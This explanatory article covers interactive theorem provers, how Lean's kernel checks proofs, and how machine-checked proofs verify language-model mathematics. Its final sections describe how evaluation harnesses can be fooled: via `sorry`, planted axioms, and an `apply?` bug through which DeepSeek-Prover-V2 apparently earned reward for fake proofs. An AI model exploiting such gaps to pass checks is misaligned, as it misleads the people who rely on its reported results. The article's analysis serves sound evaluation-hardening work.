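# Interactive theorem provers and the proof kernel: how machine-checked proofs give feedback on the reasoning of language models

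## What an interactive theorem prover is and why AI researchers use one

An interactive theorem prover, or proof assistant, is a computer program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking them. Given a proof from a person or a machine, the program checks that each step follows by the rules of logic from axioms and previously checked theorems. A small component called the kernel does the final check. Mathematicians use provers to settle doubts about long proofs, and engineers use them to show that processors, compilers and operating systems meet their specifications. In the past few years, AI researchers have started using them because a prover can check a language model's proof without an expert having to read it.

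A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. When it writes something fluent but false, such as a citation of a lemma that nobody has proved, researchers call the error a hallucination. Developers improve these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a procedure scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

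Hallucination is especially damaging in mathematics because one false step can invalidate everything that depends on it, and that step may look like all the others. Such a step can be hard to find even in a leading expert's proof. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, several mathematicians examined the proof for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles needed about a year to repair. Language models produce arguments much faster than experts can examine them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, told Anthropic that checking mathematics from language models is "typically an extremely costly human-led process".

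Someone using a prover still has to read the claim to make sure it is the right one, but doesn't have to read the argument to know that it holds.

### A short proof in Lean

Most work that combines provers with language models uses Lean. A small fact is enough to show how it works: the sum of two even numbers is even. More exactly, if m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b). In Lean the fact and its proof look like this:

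```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n a b : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm]
  rw [hn]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces four natural numbers, labels the two hypotheses `hm` and `hn`, and puts the conclusion after the last colon. The three lines after `by` are the proof script. Each line is a tactic, a command that tries to solve the current goal or reduce it to something simpler. A goal is what remains to prove at that point, together with the hypotheses available there. In his talk *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), the system's creator, compares this to a game in which the goals and hypotheses are the board and the tactics are the moves.

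The only move here is `rw`, short for "rewrite". It takes an equation, looks in the goal for the left-hand side and puts the right-hand side in its place. Lean displays the goal wherever the author places the cursor, so the author can follow the change line by line:

| Point in the script | Goal |
|---|---|
| Start | `m + n = 2 * (a + b)` |
| After `rw [hm]` | `2 * a + n = 2 * (a + b)` |
| After `rw [hn]` | `2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b)` |
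| After `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | `2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * a + 2 * b` |

The last goal has the same expression on both sides and disappears as soon as it arises. Course notes from Imperial College London explain that `rw` finishes by trying a weak version of `rfl`, the tactic that proves such goals. A tutorial by Lovett Software points out that the related tactic `rewrite` does not. If the third line used `rewrite`, the last goal would stay on the screen until the user typed `rfl`.

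Rewriting is entirely mechanical, and the result can surprise people. In an example from the Imperial notes, the goal is a + b + c = 0 and the law is x + y = y + x. An author who hopes to swap a and b instead gets the correct but unintended goal c + (a + b) = 0, because Lean groups the sum as (a + b) + c and applies the law to the first match it finds.

`Nat.mul_add` is the distributive law for natural numbers, x(y + z) = xy + xz. The script cites the law without proving it because the proof is already in a library that comes with Lean. For most other mathematics, people use Mathlib, the community's library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Michael Rothgang's slides, *Introduction to Mathlib*, give similar counts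 and add that many of the entries are automatically generated, so the totals overstate how much mathematics people have entered by hand.

*Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, a tutorial on Lean's own site, describes the tactics in a script as instructions for constructing a proof term, which is the proof in fully explicit form. The tutorial proves one small fact about the word "and" with two different scripts, then prints the terms they build, which are identical. The kernel checks only the term, not how the author arrived at it. An author who cannot yet fill a gap may write `sorry`, a placeholder that temporarily closes the goal and leaves a warning attached to the theorem.

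### Unreliable search, reliable checking

The kernel applies the same checks to a script whether it comes from a professor, a lucky guess or a language model. The method of finding a proof can therefore be unreliable as long as the checking is reliable, and all the work with language models depends on this.

Lean can accept a proof step that makes the goal impossible to prove. For example, the Lean tutorial shows a tactic called `generalize`, which replaces part of a goal with an arbitrary variable. Applying it to the 3 in 2 + 3 = 5 leaves the goal 2 + x = 5 for an arbitrary x, which nobody can prove. The user can then only undo the step or write `sorry`, but the step hasn't proved anything false.

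The idea is much older than language models. N. G. de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician, began developing the Automath system at Eindhoven in 1967. His paper *The design of Automath* describes the aim as a framework for expressing mathematical theories so that a computer could verify them. Automath had no built-in mathematics, so users wrote the axioms and definitions into "books" in its language. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) calls it the first working theorem prover. By 1976, L. S. van Benthem Jutting had used it to check all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Foundations of Analysis*.

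A prover meets the de Bruijn criterion, a standard of trust, if it stores the complete low-level proof so that a doubter can check it with a small, separate program. Storing complete proofs takes a lot of memory. Robin Milner ran into this problem at Stanford in 1972, when proofs in his proof checker, LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), soon filled the machine's memory. Paulson (2022) recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the machine could address little more than one megabyte and that dozens of researchers shared it.

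Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, stored theorems but not their proofs. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) dates the system's announcement to 1975. Discarding the proofs was safe because of ML, the programming language that Milner's group designed for the purpose. In ML, a theorem was a value of a special type, `thm`, and only the kernel's functions, one for each rule of inference, could create values of that type. For instance, the function `CONJ` took a theorem φ and a theorem ψ and returned the theorem "φ and ψ". Users could write whatever automation they liked on top of the kernel. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) stresses that faulty automation could waste a user's time but could never produce an invalid theorem, because it could create theorems only by calling the kernel's functions. Today a language model is in the position of that user-written automation, and everyone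 still has to trust the kernel.

Tactics and the method of working backwards from the goal also come from Edinburgh LCF, and most later provers adopted them. Mike Gordon developed HOL from LCF to verify computer hardware, and John Harrison's HOL Light is a variant of HOL. Work on Isabelle started in 1986, and Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel write in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that the system is still based on Milner's kernel. Automath inspired Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet, whose calculus of constructions became the basis of Coq. Coq, renamed Rocq in 2025, keeps full proof terms.

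Lean uses essentially the same logic as Rocq. De Moura started it at Microsoft, with a first commit in July 2013, according to the *About* page of Lean FRO, the non-profit that now develops it. Mathlib followed in 2017 and the current version, Lean 4, in September 2023.

### Proofs written by AI

For most of this history, people did the translating. Hales led the effort to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The effort took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines of proof scripts. Few results seemed worth that much labor, so provers remained marginal in mathematics.

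That changed within about a year. Hales calls the new practice autoformalization, in which an AI system reads a paper and writes the formal proof. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem this way, though people had to step in whenever the system got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported producing 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks. In March Math Inc. formalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, and by May a group at Meta had formalized large parts of 26 textbooks.

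The largest case is Fermat's Last Theorem. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalized the complete proof in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Dozens of copies of the model worked in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Buzzard, who has a five-year, £1 million grant for a project to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself and confirmed in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that it checks out.

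The agents made several mistakes in their reasoning along the way. On the third day, Claude was planning a step that relied on the claim that certain power series always have coefficients with bounded denominators. Another copy of the model objected, and Claude dropped the plan after working through an example in which the denominators grow without limit. The agents also reviewed one another's formal statements before trying to prove them, and they caught several false ones early. Catching these mistakes before Lean checked anything saved a good deal of effort. But the correctness of the final result did not depend on it, because every claim used in the final proof needed its own proof that the kernel accepted, and a false claim could not have had one.

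Line counts exaggerate the machine's advantage over people, because machine-written Lean is bloated. The Kepler project produced about 25,000 lines per work-year and the Fermat run more than a million lines a day, but about 2.5 million of the Fermat run's 13 million lines are generated boilerplate. Pruning cut Math Inc.'s sphere-packing proof from 500,000 lines to 200,000. Buzzard found that the Fermat code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, on a machine with 96 cores. He also thinks the result adds almost nothing to what we know about Fermat's Last Theorem, which he was already 99.9% sure was true, but he was impressed that a machine could work through thousands of pages of difficult literature in 11 days. Even with generous allowance for padding, formalizing a proof now takes far less human labor.

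New theorems are starting to come with formal proofs. OpenAI's September 8 announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came with a formalization in Lean. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, also with a Lean formalization. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lance Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that nobody needs to write Lean by hand any more, just as nobody needs to write Python by hand.

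Lean's creator, de Moura, who is not a neutral judge, argues that the choice of prover helped AI teams do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he credits Lean's expressive language and large library. Urban's topology project used a different prover, based on set theory, and Urban expected formalization to become easy in 2026 "regardless of which proof assistant is used". The size of Lean's library, Mathlib, is an advantage because a model can cite a result instead of proving it again, but the Fermat run suggests that models can now build much of what a library lacks.

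De Moura's point about speed applies to any prover. A model in training may try thousands of proofs, and the faster the kernel checks them, the more the model can learn in a given time. People also value quick feedback. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Sebastian Ullrich, who co-founded the Lean FRO, contrasts it with waiting a week for an exercise sheet to be marked. In the same article, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes that Lean does not assess whether a theorem is interesting. It will certify that 17 + 18 = 35, and it applies the same standard to a theorem about the sum of two even numbers as to Fermat's Last Theorem.

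The prover either accepts or rejects a language model's proof. This raises the questions of what an acceptance guarantees and what the model can learn from a rejection.

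## How the kernel checks a proof

The kernel mainly computes the type of an expression and compares it with another type. This is enough to check any proof, because Lean treats every proposition as a type and every proof of it as an expression of that type.

### Propositions as types

In most programming languages, types classify data. The number 3 has type `Nat`, and a function that doubles numbers has type `Nat → Nat`. In Lean, `0 = 0` is also a type, and an expression of that type is a proof that 0 equals 0. The course text *Notes on Lean* also gives the example of `1 = 0`, which is a valid type, but nobody can construct an expression of that type.

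Logical words such as "implies" and "for every" become ways of building types. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "for every x, B" is a function that takes any x and returns a proof of B for that x. The type of this second function's result depends on the value of its argument, so logicians call a system with such functions a dependent type theory.

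Types are also expressions, so they have types too. `Nat` has type `Type`, and `0 = 0` has type `Prop`, the type of propositions. In Lean, `Prop` has type `Type`, `Type` has type `Type 1`, and so on, in an infinite sequence of types called universes. A single type of all types, including itself, would be simpler, but Carneiro (2024) explains in the talk *Lean4Lean* that it would make every proposition provable, a result known as Girard's paradox.

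### The typing rules

Logicians write Γ ⊢ t : T for the judgment that the expression t has type T in the context Γ. The context lists the available variables with their types. In the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the context contains the numbers m, n, a and b, and the hypotheses `hm` and `hn`, which are also variables but have propositions as their types.

Four rules do most of the work:

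| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Γ contains x : A | Γ ⊢ x : A |
| Function | Γ, x : A ⊢ t : B | Γ ⊢ (λx : A. t) : ∀x : A. B |
| Application | Γ ⊢ f : ∀x : A. B and Γ ⊢ a : A | Γ ⊢ f a : B[a/x] |
| Conversion | Γ ⊢ t : A and Γ ⊢ A ≡ B | Γ ⊢ t : B |

The variable rule lets a proof use its hypotheses. In the function rule, λx : A. t, written `fun x => t` in Lean, is the function that takes x and returns t. This rule corresponds to proving a statement about every x by letting x be arbitrary and giving an argument that works for that x.

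The application rule goes the other way, from a general fact to a particular case. B[a/x] means B with a in place of x. If B does not mention x, then ∀x : A. B is the implication A → B, and the rule is the familiar step from "A implies B" and "A" to "B".

Substituting a term for a variable takes some care. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which documents a small teaching prover, gives the example ∀y. x = y, a strong claim that everything equals x. If a program replaces x with an outside variable also named y and confuses it with the bound y, it produces ∀y. y = y, which is trivially true. Kernels therefore usually replace the names of bound variables with numbers that count outwards to the quantifier that binds each one. These numbers, called de Bruijn indices after the designer of Automath, prevent name clashes, but the program still has to adjust them correctly whenever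 it moves an expression under a quantifier.

The conversion rule lets the kernel treat two types as the same if they are definitionally equal, written A ≡ B, which roughly means that they compute to the same expression. Computation includes replacing a defined name with its definition and applying a function, so (λx : A. t) a ≡ t[a/x]. *The Type System*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, defines a function `LengthList` that takes a type and a number and returns a type of tuples of that length. `LengthList String 2` computes to the type of two strings followed by an end marker, so Lean accepts `("Hello", "there", ())` as a member. For `LengthList String 5`, it rejects a tuple that stops after two strings.

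Definitional equality also includes proof irrelevance, which makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal. Carneiro's paper *Lean4Lean* states Lean's main judgment in 13 rules, one of which stands in for everything about inductive types and quotients.

### Checking the sum of two even numbers

The three `rw` lines that proved the running example build a fairly long proof term. Here is a shorter term for the same theorem:

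```lean
fun m n a b hm hn =>
  Eq.trans (congr (congrArg Nat.add hm) hn)
           (Eq.symm (Nat.mul_add 2 a b))
```

The proof uses four general facts about equality. `congrArg` applies a function to both sides of an equation. `congr` combines f = g, where f and g are functions, with a = b to give f a = g b. `Eq.symm` swaps the two sides of an equation, and `Eq.trans` chains a = b and b = c into a = c. The term that reaches the kernel also contains arguments that Lean fills in automatically, such as the two sides of each equation.

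The kernel works out the types from the inside outwards:

| Subterm | Its type | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `hm` | `m = 2 * a` | Variable |
| `congrArg Nat.add hm` | `Nat.add m = Nat.add (2 * a)` | Application |
| `hn` | `n = 2 * b` | Variable |
| `congr (congrArg Nat.add hm) hn` | `Nat.add m n = Nat.add (2 * a) (2 * b)` | Application |
| `Nat.mul_add 2 a b` | `2 * (a + b) = 2 * a + 2 * b` | Application |
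| `Eq.symm (Nat.mul_add 2 a b)` | `2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b)` | Application |
| `Eq.trans …` | `m + n = 2 * (a + b)` | Application and conversion |
| `fun m n a b hm hn => …` | the whole theorem | Function, six times |

At each application, the kernel infers the types of the function and the argument, and checks that the argument has the type the function requires. The second row is an equation between two functions, "add to m" and "add to 2a". For `Nat.mul_add`, the kernel looks up the distributive law, a theorem it checked earlier that holds for all k, m and n, and substitutes 2, a and b for them. It does not check the law's proof again.

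The `Eq.trans` row needs conversion because the statement contains `m + n` and the term contains `Nat.add m n`. The plus sign is notation that unfolds to `Nat.add` through a few definitions, so the two match once the kernel unfolds it. The last row turns the four numbers and two hypotheses into arguments of a function. The function's type is the formal statement, so the kernel adds the theorem to its list of known facts.

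If a language model left out `Eq.symm`, the second argument of `Eq.trans` would be a proof of 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b, but a proof of 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) is required there. The two equations are mathematically equivalent, but they are different types, and computation cannot turn one into the other while a and b are unknown, so the kernel would reject the term.

### Inductive types and recursors

`congr` and `Eq.trans` are ordinary theorems, and the kernel has no special rules for them. They are proved from the definition of equality, which is an inductive type. To define an inductive type, an author lists its constructors, the basic ways of making a member. Lean then generates a recursor, a function for using members of the type.

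The natural numbers have two constructors, `zero` and `succ`, which gives the next number. Carneiro writes their recursor as

rec : ∀(C : ℕ → U). C zero → (∀n. C n → C (succ n)) → ∀n. C n

where U is any universe. If C n is a proposition about n, this is the principle of mathematical induction: a proof for zero and a proof that each case implies the next give a proof for every n. If C n is a type of data, the same recursor defines functions by recursion. Two computation rules come with it. Applied to `zero`, the recursor returns the starting value z. Applied to `succ n`, it returns s n (rec C z s n), where s is the step function.

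Equality has one constructor, `refl`, which proves x = x. Its recursor takes proofs of x = y and C(x) and returns a proof of C(y). The other rules of equality follow from these two. For example, `congrArg` derives f x = f y from x = y by using "f x = f z" as C(z). C(x) holds by `refl`, so the recursor gives C(y), which is f x = f y. "And", "or" and "there exists" are also inductive types, and `False` is the inductive type with no constructors.

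The kernel cannot accept every such definition. Carneiro's example is a type T with a constructor that makes a member of T from any yes-or-no function on T. T would then have at least as many members as there are yes-or-no functions on T, which contradicts Cantor's theorem. Lean prevents this by forbidding T to the left of an arrow inside a constructor's argument. Lean also restricts the recursor of "there exists" so that it can prove further propositions but cannot return the object shown to exist. Without this restriction, one could extract 0 from one proof that a number exists and 1 from another. Since the two proofs are equal by proof irrelevance, it would follow that 0 = 1.

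Provers differ in how much they put in the kernel. Lean's kernel checks inductive definitions itself. Berghofer and Wenzel's *Inductive datatypes in HOL* explains that in Isabelle/HOL, a separate package constructs each datatype from the existing logic, so a new datatype requires no new trusted rule. Rocq builds recursive functions from two primitives, `fix` and `match`, and needs a checker to make sure that the recursion ends. Lean avoids that checker, but it needs trusted code to generate the recursors.

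### Checking by computation

Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, which gives two equations that hold by computation alone:

a + zero ≡ a  
a + succ n ≡ succ (a + n)

Now take the claim 2 + 2 = 4. Its proof in Lean is the single word `rfl`, which proves x = x for any x. To accept it, the kernel has to find that 2 + 2 and 4 are definitionally equal. Since 2 is short for succ (succ zero), it can compute

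2 + 2 ≡ succ (2 + succ zero) ≡ succ (succ (2 + zero)) ≡ succ (succ 2),

and that is 4. The proof term contains none of these steps. The kernel carries them out while it compares the types.

Counting this way would be impractical for large numbers, because a million would need a million copies of `succ`. According to Carneiro, Lean 4's kernel stores numerals compactly and has 15 built-in functions for arithmetic on them. It evaluates 2 + 2 by adding the two numbers as an ordinary program would. This is much faster, but it adds code that everyone has to trust.

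Computation can do less when there are variables. The equation n + 0 = n holds by `rfl`, because the first equation for addition applies directly. But 0 + n = n cannot be proved by `rfl`, because neither equation for addition applies until n is known to be `zero` or a successor. The proof uses the recursor, with C(n) as "0 + n = n". For `zero`, the claim is 0 + 0 = 0, which holds by computation. For the step, the proof takes 0 + k = k as a hypothesis and applies `succ` to both sides, which gives succ (0 + k) = succ k. By the second equation for addition, the left side is definitionally equal to 0 + succ k, so the kernel can use the conversion rule to accept this as a proof of 0 + succ k = succ k, the required claim.

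### Correct proofs that the kernel rejects

Deciding whether two expressions are definitionally equal is the hardest part of the kernel's work. Carneiro describes how Lean's kernel does this. It accepts two expressions as equal at once if they are the same object in memory, if it has already found them equal, or if they are proofs of the same proposition. If both apply the same defined function, it compares the arguments. Otherwise it unfolds a definition and tries again. The order matters a great deal in practice because the worst-case running time is what Carneiro calls "galactically large".

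No program can always correctly decide whether two Lean expressions are definitionally equal. In the 2024 talk, Carneiro shows how to build, from any computer program, two expressions whose definitional equality depends on whether the program ever stops. The construction assumes, falsely, that one cannot keep counting upwards forever. Under that assumption, Lean's rules permit a recursive function that follows the program one step at a time. A procedure that always decided definitional equality could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

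Lean's kernel deals with this by accepting less than the rules allow. Everything a correct kernel accepts can be derived from the rules, but the kernel fails to find some derivations. For instance, it may accept A ≡ B and B ≡ C but reject A ≡ C, because it does not try B as an intermediate step. An author who runs into this can insert an identity function that makes the kernel go through B. Carneiro calls the problem extremely rare.

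Some computations allowed by the rules never end. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found an example in 2020. Kernels use timeouts and depth limits to avoid running forever. In Carneiro's checker, a limit of 1,000 nested calls is enough to check all of Mathlib.

A kernel that sometimes fails to accept a correct proof is still sound, because this cannot add a false theorem to the library. But a rejection is weaker evidence against a statement than an acceptance is for it, since the statement may still be true and the rejected proof is occasionally correct.

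### Keeping the proof or only the theorem

Lean's kernel checks a term built outside the kernel. In a prover in the LCF tradition, the proof consists of calls to the kernel's own functions, so there is no term to check. For the running example, one call would combine m = 2a and n = 2b into m + n = 2a + 2b, and another would chain the result with the distributive law. Each call returns a theorem with the hypotheses it depends on, so the theorem returned by the rule for "and" includes the hypotheses of both its parts. Mike Gordon, whom Paulson quotes, compared a prover that discards the steps to "a mathematics lecturer using a small blackboard" who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make space.

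Paulson, who helped build Isabelle, thinks storing proofs isn't worth the memory, since only the kernel can create theorems anyway. Proofs have grown as fast as computers, he writes, and it is still easy to run out of memory. He would rather use his machine's 32 GB to run six automatic proof engines at once than to store proof objects. He concedes that a skeptic has to trust the kernel, since an LCF-style prover provides no certificate to check independently.

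The main argument for the other design, which stores proof terms, is that a skeptic can recheck a term with a second checker and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. This design therefore meets the de Bruijn criterion. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write a checker for Lean, notes that Lean can export its proof terms for this purpose. The guide says that writing a checker is "not an afternoon project" but that an enthusiast can do it. Peano Lab keeps proof terms for similar reasons and because they make testing easier. Its tests deliberately damage correct terms, or submit a proof of 0 = 1 that looks complete, and confirm that the checker rejects them.

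Peano Lab's developers had a practical reason to insist on a separate check. In 2026, an audit of a sibling project, Lambda Lab, found that the software could report that it had proved Peirce's law when it had not. Several bugs contributed, but the basic mistake was to let the proof-search code also mark a proof as finished.

When a language model writes a proof, the argument for keeping the proof term seems stronger than the argument for discarding it to save memory, because often nobody has read the proof. Computing resources are also less of an obstacle than they were. Lean's kernel rechecked all of Mathlib in about 45 minutes on one core of a laptop processor.

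With either design, Paulson also favors proof scripts that people can read. He argues that a readable proof may reveal a wrong definition, because the steps will not follow the expected line of reasoning. It is hard to see how this would work for millions of lines of machine-written Lean.

Both designs depend on a kernel small enough to inspect, and Lean's is not especially small. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked the Lean community how many lines of code one has to trust. Floris van Doorn estimated about 20,000 lines for Lean's kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for each of two independent checkers, lean4lean and nanoda, but warned that some of his figures might be wrong. The checkers' totals include code for displaying expressions, which a minimal checker could leave out. He also said that Lean's developers had not tried to make the kernel as small as possible, and that its boundary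 with the rest of Lean is not sharp. Peano Lab's checker has 234 lines, but it handles only basic arithmetic. At 20,000 lines, Lean's kernel is still less than 1% of the size of Mathlib, and it does not grow when the library does.

### What an acceptance guarantees

If the kernel correctly implements its rules, an accepted statement follows by those rules from the axioms its proof uses. This condition has failed in practice. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted because of a kernel bug. The rules and axioms must also be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement.

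Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. An unfinished proof that contains `sorry` has an extra entry on its list, and ordinary mathematics uses at most three:

- `propext`, or propositional extensionality, says that two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` concerns quotient types, which merge objects that some relation treats as the same, in the way that 1/2 and 2/4 are one number. It says that related objects become equal in the quotient.
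- `Classical.choice` produces a member of any type that has at least one. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) notes that it implies the axiom of choice from set theory. It also implies that every proposition is either true or false.

Mathematicians judge whether this system is consistent by comparing its strength with that of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to translate in both directions between ZFC and a type theory close to Lean's. He represented a set in type theory as a type of labels together with a function that assigns another set to each label. Hales cites this result to reassure mathematicians who are used to set theory.

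Carneiro interprets every type as a set and every expression of that type as a member of the set. A true proposition becomes a set with one member, and a false one becomes the empty set. He then proves that each typing rule respects this interpretation. Because `False` becomes the empty set, no expression can have type `False`, so Lean is consistent.

That argument needs an assumption beyond ZFC, though few mathematicians would worry about it. Each of Lean's universes above `Prop` has to be a set that is closed under all the ways of building types, and ZFC does not prove that sets that large exist. Carneiro therefore assumes inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from below by taking power sets and unions. A single proof uses finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. Lean is therefore consistent exactly if ZFC is consistent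 with n inaccessible cardinals for every n.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. A consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so if Lean is consistent, no Lean proof can show that it is. Any proof from outside Lean has to start from assumptions at least as open to doubt. The theorem does not rule out proving that a checker follows Lean's rules correctly, which the Lean4Lean project is trying to do.

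But consistency alone would not make Lean's theorems true. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) give an example in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. If ZFC is consistent, then so is the theory that adds the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC. The added axiom is then false, so a proof in this theory would hardly persuade anyone.

A statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers has a proof in Lean exactly if it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The twin prime conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem are both statements of this kind. Someone who believes these axioms and sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture should therefore believe the conjecture. Statements about all functions from the real numbers to the real numbers are not in this large class.

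Bresolin and Mamino checked in Lean only the half of their result that leads from set theory to Lean. The other half, from Lean to set theory, is the one that matters for trusting Lean, and it relies on Carneiro's interpretation. He worked that out for Lean 3, and Lean 4's kernel has since gained features that his argument does not cover, although Sebastian Ullrich's thesis deals with some of them. When Carneiro began to formalize his earlier work, he found a mistake in the proof that an expression has only one type, up to definitional equality. He still believes the claim but now calls it a conjecture. Soundness does not depend on it, because there are other ways to reach the interpretation, but the proof that his checker is correct does need it in some form. According to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026), nobody had formalized the soundness proof as of January 2026,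 so the best argument for trusting Lean's logic was still a proof on paper.

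## From a model's output to an accepted theorem

A language model writes text, which Lean has to turn into a proof term before the kernel can check it. Afterwards, an evaluation program usually decides whether to count the result as a success. In the best-documented cases of models getting credit for fake proofs, the fault was in the programs around the kernel, not in the kernel itself.

### The path of a file through Lean

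When a model has written the proof about two even numbers, with its three `rw` lines, Lean reads the file one command at a time, in stages. *Elaboration and Compilation*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes these stages.

The parser first turns the characters into a tree that shows the command's structure. Lean lets users add their own notation, so one command can change how Lean parses the next.

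Elaboration then translates the tree into the kernel's explicit language. Lean expands abbreviations, works out that `+` here means addition of natural numbers, and fills in the arguments that the author left out. It also runs the tactics, which build the proof term.

Lean passes the statement and the term to the kernel. If the kernel accepts them, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, its record of the definitions and theorems available so far. At the end of the file, Lean saves the additions to disk, so other files can import the theorem without Lean checking it again.

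The evaluation program, which is separate from Lean, comes last. A research group writes or borrows one to run Lean on a model's files, read the messages and count the successes. During reinforcement learning, its results become the model's reward.

Users don't have to trust the tactics, because the kernel rejects any faulty term they build. A bug in `rw`, for example, can only make a proof fail. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives an extreme example. Aesop, a library that searches for proofs automatically, uses a data type that the kernel's rules forbid. Its developers marked the type `unsafe`, which allows it in programs but not in proofs. The proofs Aesop finds are still ordinary terms, so anyone can check them without trusting Aesop.

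This argument has two limits. It covers the proof but not the statement, which also goes through the parser and the elaborator. If an earlier line in the file changed the meaning of `+`, the kernel could correctly accept a proof of a different statement from the one intended. The argument also assumes that the tactics don't tamper with the checking. A tactic can do whatever an ordinary program can, including changing files on the computer or adding a theorem to the environment without sending it to the kernel.

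### Why "it compiles" is not enough

The simplest evaluation program accepts a proof if Lean processes the file without an error. This test is much weaker than confirming that the kernel accepted a proof of the intended statement from the standard axioms alone.

A Lean file that contains `sorry` compiles with a warning instead of an error, because people need to work on unfinished files. Lean turns `sorry` into a use of the axiom `sorryAx`, which supplies a proof of any statement. Authors can also declare their own axioms, so a file that assumes its conclusion compiles too.

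Placeholders can cause trouble in definitions too. Lean used to treat any two uses of `sorry` with the same type as equal, so it could "prove" that two unfinished definitions agreed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.16.0* (2025) release notes describe a change that makes each `sorry` distinct. But if a function f from numbers to numbers is defined as a single `sorry`, Lean can still prove f(0) = f(1), because both are the same unknown number.

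Benchmarks for language models usually state each problem as a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, warn that a model may then cite the unproved theorem as established fact. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which has Lean check that a statement makes sense without adding it to the environment. Their automated checks of five benchmarks also flagged 199 axioms in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems. A model can "prove" any statement that its file contains as an axiom by citing that axiom.

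### Three proofs of theorems that did not exist

A file can even compile when the kernel never checked the theorem. This happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model for writing Lean proofs that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. At least three of the proofs DeepSeek presented were fake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count one on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, and two on PutnamBench, which uses problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

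The proofs used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for lemmas that might help. It is meant for interactive use, where a person reads the suggestions and chooses one. Until then, `apply?` closes the goal with a placeholder, as `sorry` does, and Lean normally gives the same warning.

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why Lean gave no warning. When Lean fails to elaborate part of a proof, it reports the error, inserts a placeholder and continues. It then suppresses later errors that involve the placeholder, because the first error probably caused them. But `apply?` used this kind of placeholder without reporting any error. The fake proofs also contained an unrelated mistake, and Lean suppressed that error too. The mistake still stopped elaboration, so Lean never sent the theorem to the kernel or added it to the environment, but the user saw no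 errors or warnings.

Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO called this a bad user interface bug but not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the supposed theorem to prove anything else. A later line that cited it failed with an "unknown identifier" error. Morrison thought that anyone running an AI system or grading students' work should check that the theorem is in the environment. A tool that Rob Lewis had written to grade homework did this check, and on Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used, it reported that the declaration was missing.

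The bug stopped affecting these proofs in version 4.13, but Zhu found a related case in the then-current version, and the developers fixed it in 4.20.

Zhu thinks the model came across this obscure bug through a very large number of random attempts. Once a few fake proofs had earned a reward, training would have made similar proofs more likely, without any intention to cheat. *LeanTree* (2025), a paper on proof search, suggests that the bug also explains a puzzling result in DeepSeek's own report. The version of the model with 7 billion parameters had beaten the one with 671 billion on some problems involving cardinal numbers, which DeepSeek discussed under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". The smaller model may have learned to exploit `apply?` while the larger one had not. Exploiting the bug is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without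 doing the intended task.

### Four levels of checking

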